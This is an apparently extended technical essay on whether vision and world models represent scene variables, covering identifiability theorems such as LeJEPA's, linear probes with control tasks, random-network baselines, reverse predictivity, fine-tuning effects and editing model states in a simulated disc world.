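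Exact calculation is rarely possible, since two randomly chosen scenes almost never give the same pixels. One approximation is to add a little noise to the images, render many scenes, and weight each scene by how well its image matches x. Another is to train a large network on as many labelled renderings as it can use. Its score on new scenes is an estimated lower bound on the best achievable score, since a better network might score higher.

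A good model can also fall short of the ceiling even when the probe works correctly. A predictor needs only the information that helps it forecast later frames, sometimes called the causal state, so it may discard plainly visible details that don't affect those frames.

### Learning without labels

Even when every image determines its scene, a model trained only on images might not learn the scene variables. The calculation above uses the renderer, but the model has neither the renderer nor the record. The model's variables might carry all the information in z but mix it in ways that no one can undo without labels. A variable is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to a named set of harmless changes such as a rotation. Identifiability matters for ontology identification because with it an experimenter would know in advance how the model's variables relate to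 the scene's.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that images alone aren't enough. They study disentangled representations, in which each learned variable follows one scene variable. The argument is easiest to follow with two:

1. Let z₁ be the ball's sideways position and z₂ the lamp's brightness. Suppose they are independent and, after rescaling, each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
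2. Rotate them by 45° to get u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are also independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Write a second renderer that takes u, rotates it back to z and runs the first renderer. It draws the same images equally often.
4. A learner that receives only images will produce the same variables whichever renderer drew them. If its variables match z, they are mixed with respect to u, because moving the ball by one unit changes both u₁ and u₂ by 0.71.

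The images contain no evidence against "position plus brightness" as a variable, though a person would find it a bizarre thing to measure. The same construction works for other distributions. It converts each variable to its percentile and then to a Gaussian value, rotates the results, and reverses the conversions. The theorem requires at least two independent variables, which can be mixed in infinitely many ways, including nonlinear ones. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent variables.

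They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image collections with known true variables. The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Adding the strength of each method's penalty raised this to 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Telling good runs from bad ones required the true variables. Settings picked for their score on one collection matched or beat a randomly chosen model 81% of the time with a new seed on the same collection, but only 59% of the time on a different collection.

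The experiment is weaker evidence about today's large vision models than the theorem is, because all six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder and the images were simple. The theorem does not rule out success in practice either. The longer version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary ways of generating data. Real data may have extra structure that a method can exploit.

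### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Researchers have proved identifiability under several additional assumptions. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) lists results that use auxiliary variables, time, interventions and altered copies of the same image, among others. In the position and brightness example, each kind of information can be evidence against the rotated variables.

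An auxiliary variable is something the learner observes alongside the image, such as which room it comes from. Suppose position has variance 1 in both rooms, but brightness has variance 0.25 in one and 4 in the other. The true variables are independent in each room, but the rotated variables have a covariance of 0.375 in the first and −1.5 in the second. A learner that requires independence within each room will therefore reject the rotated variables. Ruling out nonlinear mixtures generally requires more rooms.

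Changes over time can also reveal the rotation if the variables change at different speeds. Suppose position has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next and brightness has 0.5. Then u₁ in one frame has a correlation of 0.2 with u₂ in the next, while position in one frame has no correlation with brightness in the next. If both changed at the same speed, the correlation between u₁ and u₂ would disappear and the rotation would again be undetectable.

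An intervention changes one scene variable and leaves the others unchanged. Turning up the lamp changes one of the true variables but both of the rotated ones. Several views of a scene share some variables and differ in others. If two pictures show the same objects under different lamps, the learner can separate the objects' variables from the lighting, but not the ball's position from the cube's, because neither position changes between the pictures.

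### The LeJEPA theorem

LeJEPA trains an image encoder without labels. One term in its loss penalizes differences between the encodings of two related images, such as two frames of one video. An encoder could minimize this term by giving every image the same encoding, so a second term pushes the distribution of encodings towards a Gaussian with independent entries of variance 1.

Klindt and colleagues prove that in one kind of world this recovers the scene variables up to a rotation. The world has N independent variables, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the second image in each pair comes from

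z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two images' variables. Every variable has the same ρ. Write h(z) = f(g(z)) for the result of rendering a scene and encoding the image. The encoder has exactly N outputs, and the theorem assumes that training makes h(z) exactly Gaussian. Then

E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² ≥ 2(1 − ρ)N,

with equality only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

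To see why, take one output of the encoder and split it into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Let w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on be their shares of its variance. For Gaussian variables, the correlation between the two images is ρ for the linear part, ρ² for the quadratic part and ρ³ for the cubic part, and the parts do not interact. The output's overall correlation is therefore

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …,

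which is at most ρ and equals ρ only if the output is entirely linear. With ρ = 0.9, an output that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.882. Since the variance is fixed, a lower correlation means a greater distance between the paired encodings, so training penalises every departure from linearity.

The theorem assumes premise 2. If the renderer draws two different scenes identically, the encoder must give them the same numbers, so h(z) = Qz cannot hold. For example, the encoder could not recover the lone sphere's size and distance, however well it was trained.

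"Up to a linear map" means that each scene variable is a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs, though no single output need correspond to a scene variable. The rotation here also preserves distances between scenes, so a plan that depends only on distance to a goal is the same in the encoder's variables as in the true ones. But training does not determine which weighted sum is the ball's position and which is the lamp's brightness, so someone still has to label some scenes. With twelve variables and no errors, thirteen suitably varied labelled scenes would be enough to find the linear map, whereas no fixed number would be enough for the arbitrary nonlinear mixtures in the impossibility theorem.

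Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, unchanging distributions and additive noise, only Gaussian variables give this linear guarantee. In other cases, training favours the function of the variable that changes most slowly. If a ball wanders between two walls and spends equal time everywhere between them, that function is a sine curve that flattens near the walls, so the encoder can recover the ball's position only in a distorted form.

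It also matters that the variables change at equal speeds. Suppose position has a correlation of 0.99 between the two images and brightness has 0.95. The squared position, suitably rescaled, has a correlation of 0.98, which is higher than that of brightness, so an encoder with two outputs could lower its loss by using both for position and dropping brightness. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of substitution when they gave the variables different speeds.

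The guarantee weakens gradually when training falls short of the optimum. Let δ be how far the loss is above its linear minimum, ε the distance of the outputs' covariance matrix from the identity, and D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). The mean squared error of the best rotation is then at most D + (ε + D)². With ρ = 0.95, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.011, summed over variables that each have variance 1. The bound gets looser as ρ approaches 1, because the loss hardly penalises nonlinearity when the images are nearly identical. It doesn't give the number of images or training steps an encoder needs to reach a given δ and ε.

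### Testing the theorem

In the simplest experiments, two Gaussian variables passed through distortions such as a spiral, and the encoder recovered them up to a rotation. The spiral leaves the overall distribution Gaussian, so requiring a Gaussian output isn't enough to undo it, and the encoder also needs the paired images.

Klindt and colleagues then tried up to 4,096 variables, with an invertible network in place of a renderer. A linear readout of the encoder explained over 99.9% of the variance for up to 2,048 variables. At 4,096 it fell to 66%, and training on larger batches restored it. This was a favourable test, because the encoder had the same architecture as the network it had to invert, but run backwards. Even without the encoder, a linear readout of the scrambled data explained 72% to 78% of the variance.

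A more informative test used 64-by-64-pixel rendered images of a two-jointed robot arm. When the joint angles followed the Gaussian process in the theorem, a linear readout explained 95% of their variance at high values of ρ. The encoder had only two outputs, so this score can't be due to a large number of features. Kutluozen and colleagues show that having many features lets even random networks score highly.

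They then kept the renderer but took the angles from a trained controller moving the arm towards targets. With images eight frames apart, the readout explained 80% of the variance for the shoulder and 78% for the wrist. With adjacent frames, it explained 71% for the shoulder and none for the wrist. Recovery can therefore succeed or fail with the same renderer, depending on which scenes it draws.

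The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of non-Gaussian variables, because the controller's movements broke several assumptions at once. The two joints moved at different speeds, and the wrist stayed mostly near two positions. The evaluation images came from the Gaussian process in both cases, which put the controller-trained encoder at a further disadvantage. Premise 2 also fails because an arm turned by 190° looks the same as one turned by −170°, although the recorded angles differ by 360°. The shoulder angle was beyond half a turn in 13.6% of the controller's data, but in fewer than 0.2% of the Gaussian samples.

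Another experiment gave the encoder the wrong number of outputs. With eight true variables, an encoder with four outputs recovered 49% of the variance, and one with twelve recovered 99%. The smaller encoder kept a four-dimensional part of the scene nearly intact and lost the rest. The theory doesn't predict which part survives, so an encoder with too few outputs might lose the variable someone asks about.

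The true variables behind photographs aren't known, so Klindt and colleagues tested whether probes could predict human annotations, such as whether an object looked smaller than usual. Across nine annotated properties, linear probes on LeJEPA averaged 67.7% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for DINO, another label-free method trained on the same photographs. More flexible probes gained only 1 to 3 percentage points. The annotations are noisy and the best achievable score is unknown, so Klindt and colleagues draw no conclusions about differences between models from that gain.

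### What the guarantee is worth

Unlike a high probe score, an identifiability theorem gives a reason to expect the same correspondence whenever its assumptions hold. With LeJEPA, the experimenter knows before looking at the encoder that a linear translation exists, and needs labels only to find it. However, such a theorem covers a particular training method, and this one does not apply to a predictor that learns by forecasting pixels.

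An experimenter can design a renderer to meet the assumptions by choosing the number of variables, drawing them independently from Gaussian distributions, and making them all change at the same speed. But the scene with the ball and cube doesn't meet them as described. The cube's rotation is circular, the presence of the ball is a yes-or-no fact, and the two positions depend on each other because the objects can't overlap. Klindt and colleagues leave dependent and non-Euclidean variables as open questions. A scene built from smoothly drifting positions and brightnesses could fit the theorem, but it would exclude facts like whether the diamond is still in the vault.

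Outside the renderer, the assumptions are much harder to justify. Klindt and colleagues argue that the variables that matter for a task are often sums of many small influences, so they tend towards a Gaussian distribution. They call this an argument rather than evidence, and say that observations alone can't show whether the world's variables are Gaussian.

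## Reading a variable out and showing that the model represents it

Identifiability theorems don't cover most trained models, so an experimenter usually has to search a model's features for the scene variables. The standard tool is a probe. Premise 3 is that when a probe's readings match the renderer's record, the model represents what the probe reads.

Suppose the variable is the ball's distance y, and a network turns each image x into 768 features f(x). A linear probe predicts

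ŷ = w · f(x) + b,

where w is a list of 768 weights and b is a constant. The experimenter leaves the network unchanged, renders a few thousand scenes, and chooses the w and b that minimise

Σ (y − ŷ)² + α‖w‖².

The sum runs over the rendered scenes, and α sets the penalty on large weights. This method is called ridge regression. The experimenter then renders new scenes and compares the probe's distances with the recorded ones. New scenes are essential because a probe with 769 adjustable numbers can usually fit 769 scenes exactly, even if the features are pure noise.

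The usual scores are R² and the correlation between ŷ and y. Correlation is not affected by errors of scale and offset, so a probe that doubles every distance has a perfect correlation but a negative R².

### Control tasks

Language researchers worried early on that a probe might learn its task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from the language network ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict them. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

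| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with the large hidden layer memorises so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. When comparing networks, selectivity can also show an effect of training that accuracy barely reflects. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. The probe on the trained layer therefore probably relied less on recognising individual words.

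*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise the tags. Researchers still use the method. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a standard check, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to reasoning steps by giving random labels to positions in the chain.

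Rendered scenes need a different control, because randomly sampled scenes almost never repeat and a random label for one scene would not help the probe predict the label for the next. An experimenter could render the ball with one of a hundred surface patterns, assign each pattern a random number, and train the probe to predict the number. A high score would mean that the probe can memorise patterns.

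### Accurate readouts from random networks

Control tasks measure what the probe can do alone, so they don't rule out an accurate readout from an untrained network. For example, such a network might have a thousand features, each a random wavy function of the image. No single feature measures the ball's distance, but some rise and others fall as the ball moves away, and a well-chosen weighted sum can cancel the waves and leave the distance.

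Kutluozen and colleagues give a precise version of this, based on classical results about random features. Suppose there are k scene variables, and no feature is ever larger than K in absolute value. The proof has four steps:

1. Write each scene variable as an average over all possible random features, with each feature multiplied by a weight. This requires the variable to depend smoothly enough on the image. Let B² be an upper bound on the average squared weight.
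2. Draw d features at random and average over only those, using the same weights. This smaller average is a linear readout.
3. As with an opinion poll, the error shrinks as the sample grows. The expected squared error, summed over the k variables, is at most kK²B²/d.
4. The probability that the squared error exceeds ε is therefore at most kK²B²/(dε).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, a readout with squared error no greater than ε exists whenever

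d ≥ kK²B² ÷ (εδ).

For one variable with variance 1 and K²B² = 10, a thousand untrained features are enough for a 90% chance of an R² of at least 0.9.

The proposition applies only to variables that the image determines, so it depends on premise 2. It also guarantees only that a good readout exists, and finding it may take many labelled scenes. B² can be very large for a variable that changes the image in small or complicated ways, such as the position of a small object in a cluttered scene. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether random features do well at the sizes people use.

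### Asking how much of the network a variable explains

Kutluozen and colleagues propose a stricter standard than readability. Rescale and mix the scene variables so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated, and call the result z̃. A network is a linear world model of those variables if

f(x) = Wz̃ + μ + e(x),

where W is a matrix, μ is a constant, and the remainder e(x) is uncorrelated with z̃ and has at most σ² times the variance of Wz̃. If σ² is 0, the features are simply a linear copy of the scene. If it is large, the scene variables may still be perfectly readable, but most of what varies in the network is something else.

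They propose three tests. The first, reverse predictivity, runs the regression backwards and predicts the features from the scene variables:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz − μ‖² ÷ E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²,

where W and μ are now the best choices for predicting f from z. This is the share of the features' total variance that a linear function of the scene variables explains. For a linear world model it is at least 1/(1 + σ²).

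The idea comes from neuroscience. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) compared artificial networks with recordings from macaque brains. Predictions between monkeys worked equally well in both directions, but predictions between networks and monkeys did not.

A small example shows how the forward and reverse scores can come apart. Let y be the ball's distance, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose a network has 18 uncorrelated features:

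| Feature | What it contains | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3y | 9 |
| 2 | Something uncorrelated with y | 25 |
| 3 to 18 | Sixteen other things uncorrelated with y | 1 each, 16 in total |

A probe can divide feature 1 by 3 and recover the distance exactly, so the forward R² is 1. In the other direction, y predicts feature 1 perfectly but contributes nothing to a linear prediction of the other features, so the reverse R² is 9/50, or 18%.

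That 18% needs a yardstick, because one variable can't linearly explain everything in a network with many independent features. Principal components are the uncorrelated directions in which the features vary most, listed from largest to smallest. With r independent scene variables, the linear prediction of the features has at most r dimensions, and no r-dimensional part of the features has more variance than the first r principal components. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the components' variances, then

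R²_rev ≤ C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) ÷ (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

In the example, r is 1 and the largest component is feature 2, so the ceiling is 25/50, or 50%. The reverse R² for the distance is 18%, which is 36% of the ceiling. If we replace feature 2 with 25 unrelated features of variance 1, the reverse R² is still 18%, but the ceiling falls to 18% too, so the distance reaches the ceiling and is the network's largest component.

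The second test, spectral concentration, rescales each of the first r principal components to variance 1 and measures how much of their variance the scene variables explain. It gives 0 for the original example and 1 for the modified one. The third test fits a probe under one set of conditions and evaluates it under another, such as a new drawing style.

### A simulation where everything is known

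Kutluozen and colleagues checked the tests on a small artificial world with two scene variables. They passed the variables through 256 fixed random cosine waves and then through a two-layer network with 4 to 1,024 features. They left some networks at their random starting weights and trained others to output the two variables through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

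Once the random networks had about 100 features, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly. At 1,024 features, the forward R² was 1.000 for both trained and random networks. The reverse R² was 0.99 for networks trained with weight decay, 0.78 for networks trained without it, and about 0.2 for random networks.

Weight decay probably matters because reading a variable from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so penalising large weights pushes the variable into the directions where the features vary most. In the networks trained with weight decay, two components carried 99.6% of the variance. Networks can therefore perform a task equally well while devoting very different shares of their variance to the variables.

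The other tests separated trained networks from random ones less clearly. Spectral concentration was near 1 for trained networks, but for random ones it rose from 0.16 at 4 features to 0.71 at 1,024. Kutluozen and colleagues tested extrapolation by fitting probes on scenes near the middle of the range and trying them on scenes near the edges. Probes on wide random networks did almost as well as probes on trained ones.

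### One layout in two drawing styles

Real vision models don't train on labelled scene variables, so Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World to test such models. Each scene has four people and two animals, and 20 numbers vary: every figure's sideways position and depth, and each person's facing direction and skin hue. One program draws the layout as an underwater scene with a dolphin and a turtle (AquaWorld), and another draws the same layout as a western with two horses (WestWorld). Each style has 10,000 images, and the main results concern the 12 position variables.

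The main test model was DINOv3-B/16, a vision network trained on images without labels. It divides an image into patches and produces 768 features for each patch and another 768 that summarise the whole image. The comparison network had the same design but random weights.

| Measure | DINOv3-B/16 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², penalty chosen by cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.66 |
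| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling, AquaWorld | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation within a style, averaged patches | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation across styles, averaged patches | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Comparing the networks at a fixed penalty is misleading, because the random network's forward score doubles when the penalty α changes. The random networks' features had 14 to 29 times less total variance than the pretrained networks' features. Getting the same readings from smaller features requires larger weights, so the penalty term, which is proportional to the sum of squared weights, grows by the same factor. Cross-validation avoids this problem by trying several values of α on held-out parts of the training data and keeping the best.

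Training still helped, especially for small objects. With the fixed penalty, the random network's forward R² was 0.41 for people and 0.17 for animals, while DINOv3 scored 0.89 and 0.87. So at 768 features, random networks do not match trained ones on every variable, though they might in the limit of very wide networks.

Positions also explain about ten times as large a share of the variance in DINOv3 as in the random network. Some of the remaining 82% may still be related to the scene, because facing direction and skin hue also vary and Kutluozen and colleagues left them out of this calculation. But the network is clearly far from a linear copy of the 12 positions. Increasing its size doesn't bring it closer. From the smallest DINOv3 model tested to the largest, the forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while the reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

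A control on raw pixels makes these results harder to interpret. Kutluozen and colleagues shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and applied the same tests to the colour values. The forward R² was 0.995, higher than DINOv3's. The positions took up 42% of their ceiling, compared with 31% for DINOv3 when averaged over both styles. Raw pixels probably score so well because every figure stays in its own lane, so certain pixels change steadily as it moves. Beating a random network is therefore evidence that training preserved or organised the positions, but a network that copied the image would also pass.

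### Changing the drawing style

Changing the style is a harder test because the probe has to work on pictures unlike the ones it learned from. DINOv3's average correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.65 and the random network's fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so the gap between them stayed at about 0.4. Kutluozen and colleagues consider this the strongest sign that DINOv3 has directions for position that don't depend on style.

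This evidence is weaker than it looks. With a cross-validated penalty, the gap within a style is only 0.22, and the results for other networks are less encouraging. For CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model, the correlation across styles was 0.34, against 0.31 for its random version. For ResNet-50, an older design, the random version did better, at 0.46 against 0.27, although Kutluozen and colleagues leave that network out of their counts because its untrained normalisation layers make the comparison awkward. Transfer may sometimes come from features that stay close to the image.

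Correlation also overstates how well the transfer works for someone who needs actual positions. Without correction, the R² across styles was −58.8, because the features have different scales in the two styles. After the readings were rescaled with labels from half of the new-style data, DINOv3's summary features reached an R² of 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. A reporter built this way would often be right about whether a person was further left than usual, but its coordinates would be poor. The scene variables and their meanings were the same in both styles, so the loss is entirely due to how the network's features respond to the drawing style.

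### Simpler benchmarks, stranger results

Kutluozen and colleagues also used three older image collections with known scene variables, built to study disentanglement. dSprites has flat white shapes, 3D Shapes has a coloured object in a simple room, and the version of MPI3D used here has realistic renderings of an object on a robot arm. Each cell gives the pretrained score, then the random network's score.

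| Images | Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DINOv3-B/16 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| dSprites | CLIP | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.20 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3-B/16 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| 3D Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.91 |
| MPI3D | DINOv3-B/16 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
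| MPI3D | CLIP | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.09 |

On dSprites, the scene variables are much easier to read out from DINOv3 than from a random network, but they explain nearly seven times as large a share of the random network's variance. Position, size and colour account for much of what changes in pictures of one object on a plain background. On 3D Shapes, the scene variables linearly explain 84% of the variance in the raw pixels, compared with 17% on SVG-World. A random network that roughly preserves the image keeps that share, while a trained network has features for many other things. Results on photographs of faces are closer to those on SVG-World.

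Reverse R² also depends on how the experimenter encodes the scene variables. Kutluozen and colleagues encoded cyclic variables such as hue as a sine and a cosine. With this encoding, DINOv3's reverse R² on 3D Shapes is 0.56 below the random network's, but it is 0.08 above when each variable is a plain number. Two of the six comparisons change sign in this way. An experimenter therefore has to settle on an encoding before comparing networks, and a ranking by reverse predictivity doesn't show which networks represent more about the scene.

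Variables can be harder to read out when an image contains several similar objects. Kutluozen and colleagues drew cartoon faces with known positions, sizes and colours. With one face per image, the values read from DINOv3 for all nine geometric variables had correlations of at least 0.98 with the true values. With two faces anywhere on the canvas, no variable's R² was above about 0.45. SVG-World does not expose this difficulty, because its animals are in lanes and an animal's location identifies it. A reporter for a room with two similar balls would need to match each distance to the right ball.

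### What high and low scores can support

A low reverse score rules out a linear world model of the chosen variables, but the network may still represent them in another form. In the 18-feature example, suppose y has a Gaussian distribution and feature 2 is 3.54(y² − 1), which has variance 25 and no correlation with y. Features 1 and 2 then depend only on the distance and together account for 68% of the variance, but the reverse R² is still 18%. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a variable encoded along a curve scores low for this reason.

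Facts that rarely change also score low. If the diamond is missing from one scene in a hundred, the yes-or-no variable for its presence has a variance of 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for a fact that is true half the time. Even if both shift the features by the same amount, the diamond's presence adds about 25 times less to the explained variance. So reverse predictivity is badly suited to detecting whether a model represents a rare event like a theft, which is the kind of fact that matters most in the vault.

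Superposition is another problem, and it affects forward probes too. It occurs when a network stores more concepts than it has features by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a scene contains exactly one object, and two features are set to (1, 0) for a ball, (0, 1) for a cube, and (0.5, 0.5) for a cone. The encoding is linear because each object adds its own fixed direction. But a linear probe's output for the cone is always the average of its outputs for the ball and the cube, so no threshold can separate the cone from both, although a nonlinear rule easily could.

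A linear probe's failure is poor evidence that a model lacks a concept. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider a million concepts, with a hundred active at once. They estimate that nonlinear methods need about 920 features to recover which concepts are active, while linear methods need about 20,000. A typical language model has about 4,096 features per layer, which is enough for the nonlinear methods but not the linear ones. But *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that an arbitrarily powerful nonlinear probe may succeed because of its own flexibility rather than because the model represents the concept.

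Kutluozen and colleagues treat their three tests as necessary conditions for a linear world model, and the random networks on 3D Shapes show why passing them isn't sufficient. Even a real linear world model might not use the variable as the probe suggests, and some probes can read a state but can't be used to steer it.

Premise 3 therefore holds only weakly. A good forward score on new scenes shows that the features contain the variable in an accessible form. Scores well above those of a random network and the raw pixels are evidence that training contributed to this. For ontology identification, the variable's share of the variance matters less than whether the readout keeps working when the scenes change, because a reporter needs the same translation from the predictor's features to the diamond to be right in situations that no one has labelled.

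### Changing the model in order to test it

The methods so far fit a probe to a frozen network. Experimenters can instead fine-tune the whole network, training it further on the variable of interest, and treat quick or accurate learning as a sign that the network already represented that variable. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this can produce both false positives and false negatives.

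In one experiment, Internò and colleagues used a network with 109 million parameters that had learned to predict the paths of planets. Vafa and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned such a network to report gravitational force and concluded that it had not learned Newton's law. Internò and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, compared the result with a linear probe on the frozen network, and tested both on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range.

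| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The frozen network contained a good linear estimate of force, but an experimenter who looked only at the fully fine-tuned network would conclude that it represented almost nothing about force. The fine-tuning data had a single value for the star's mass, so the network could reduce its error on that data without learning anything that held for other stars.

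Internò and colleagues say that fine-tuning erased the network's information about speed and radius, but the evidence for this is less clear than the evidence that its force predictions failed. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with these variables fell by only about 0.15, which seems small compared with the collapse in the force predictions. The network may have kept some of the information and learned a poor rule for using it. Internò and colleagues also chose which layer to probe by its score on the same 50 test sets, which gives the frozen probe a slight advantage.

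A simulated supernova produced the opposite mistake. The networks had not learned to predict the explosion well, and a frozen probe for its internal energy had an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18% and raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.71, but the network had learned during the test to estimate the energy.

Fine-tuning was less misleading in two simulations. For turbulent gas, the correlation was 0.83 with the frozen probe and 0.81 after full fine-tuning. For a red supergiant star, the average error was 18% with the frozen probe and 21% after full fine-tuning. The orbit result may therefore depend heavily on the narrow fine-tuning data. The random-feature argument also applies to the frozen probes, so they need the same controls. The main comparisons include raw inputs but no untrained network.

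The same problem could affect a reporter. If its training also changes the predictor's weights, correct answers might reflect what the predictor learned from the reporter's labels. An experimenter with a renderer can check for this by fine-tuning an untrained network of the same design on the same labels. If the untrained network then does equally well on new scenes, the score is no evidence that the original predictor represented the answers.

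## Editing the model's state and checking it against the renderer

Premise 4 is that the model's outputs depend on the scene variables in the same way the renderer's images do. The test moves the ball in both the recorded scene z and the predictor's features f, producing a changed scene z* and changed features f*, and compares the two resulting images. Because the predictor forecasts the next frame, the correct image comes from advancing z* by one frame and rendering it.

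If the model's forecast after the edit matches the renderer's image, the model is editable with respect to the ball's position. The test is exact because the renderer supplies the correct image. A real room can't be filmed at the same moment with the ball somewhere else, so an experimenter could only judge the forecast by eye.

### A world of two discs

Brodjian and colleagues ran this test on Rayworld, a flat world in which two discs move in straight lines at constant speed. An observer looks into a field that widens with depth. The renderer casts 128 rays from the observer, and each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits (0.4 for one disc, 0.8 for the other) or 0 if it hits neither, so a frame is a single row of 128 numbers. The eight scene variables are the positions and velocities of the two discs.

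Rays don't record depth. A disc's distance affects only how many rays it covers and which disc hides the other. The field of view at any depth is as wide as that depth, so a disc of width 1 covers about 32 rays at a depth of 4 and about 13 at a depth of 10.

The predictor is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. It was trained only to predict the next frame, on 18 million sequences of frames. Its mean squared error is 0.00106, close to the best possible error of about 0.0008 and far below the 0.0726 of a predictor that always outputs the average frame. If an edit fails, then, the cause is not poor prediction.

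Each edit moves one disc to a random free place at frame 20 and leaves both velocities unchanged. Brodjian and colleagues scored every editing method on 1,000 such moves and skipped moves that changed fewer than two rays.

### Three ways to edit the features

The three methods differ in how they compute f*. All three learn from ordinary scenes, paired with the features the predictor computes for each scene, without training on the images the edits should produce.

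*Pseudoinverse injection* starts from a linear probe, Wf + b, that predicts the eight scene variables. It makes the smallest change to the features that gives the probe the desired reading:

f* = f + α·W⁺(z* − Wf − b).

W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which converts a change in the reading into the smallest change in the features that produces it. A step size α of 1 makes the probe read z* exactly. For example, take one scene variable and two features, with W = (3, 4) and b = 0. Features of (1, 0) give a reading of 3. To raise it to 8, the method adds 5 × (3, 4) ÷ 25 = (0.6, 0.8). The new features are (1.6, 0.8), and the probe reads 4.8 + 3.2 = 8.

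*Gradient steering* uses a more flexible probe with a hidden layer. It takes 100 small steps that each reduce the difference between the probe's reading and the target:

f ← f − η∇L(probe(f), z*).

Here L is the probe's error relative to z* and η is the step size. The method edits the features at one layer and again at every later layer.

*The inverse map* runs in the opposite direction from a probe. A small network m learns to predict the features from the scene variables, and the method overwrites the features at one layer with its output:

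f* = m(z*).

The first two formulas work only if the model uses the directions that a probe reads. The inverse map doesn't have this requirement, so it can show that scene variables can control the model even when both probe-based methods fail.

### Scoring an edit

The Edit Index considers only the rays that the edit should change. Let d_old be the root-mean-square difference between the edited forecast and the next frame of the original scene, and let d_new be its difference from the next frame of the changed scene. Then

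Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) ÷ (d_old + d_new).

If the edited forecast differs from the original scene's frame by 0.3 and from the changed scene's frame by 0.1, the Edit Index is (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = +0.5. A score of +1 means the forecast matches the changed scene's frame exactly, and −1 means it matches the original's exactly.

Edit Fidelity compares whole frames because an edit could put the disc in the right place but ruin the rest of the picture. It is 1 minus the ratio of the edited forecast's error to the unedited forecast's error, with both errors measured against the frame of the changed scene. An edit that cuts the error from 0.20 to 0.06 has a fidelity of 0.7. Brodjian and colleagues count a method as successful if its index is at least +0.4 and its fidelity is at least 0.25.

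### Readable scenes that resist editing

In standard Rayworld, the linear probe explains 87% of the variance in the scene variables, but edits through the probes fail. Pseudoinverse injection has an Edit Index of −0.10 and gradient steering has −0.16, both with a fidelity of 0.04. When α is 1, the linear probe decodes the disc at its new position, but the predicted frame doesn't show it there. Edits through the inverse map succeed, with an Edit Index of +0.59 and a fidelity of 0.66.

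The same kind of network is easy to edit when it learns Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing tokens to trap lines of the opponent's tokens, which then change colour. The model receives a list of moves and predicts the next one. An edit changes the colour of one token, and the correct response is the list of moves that would then be legal. All three methods score about +0.8.

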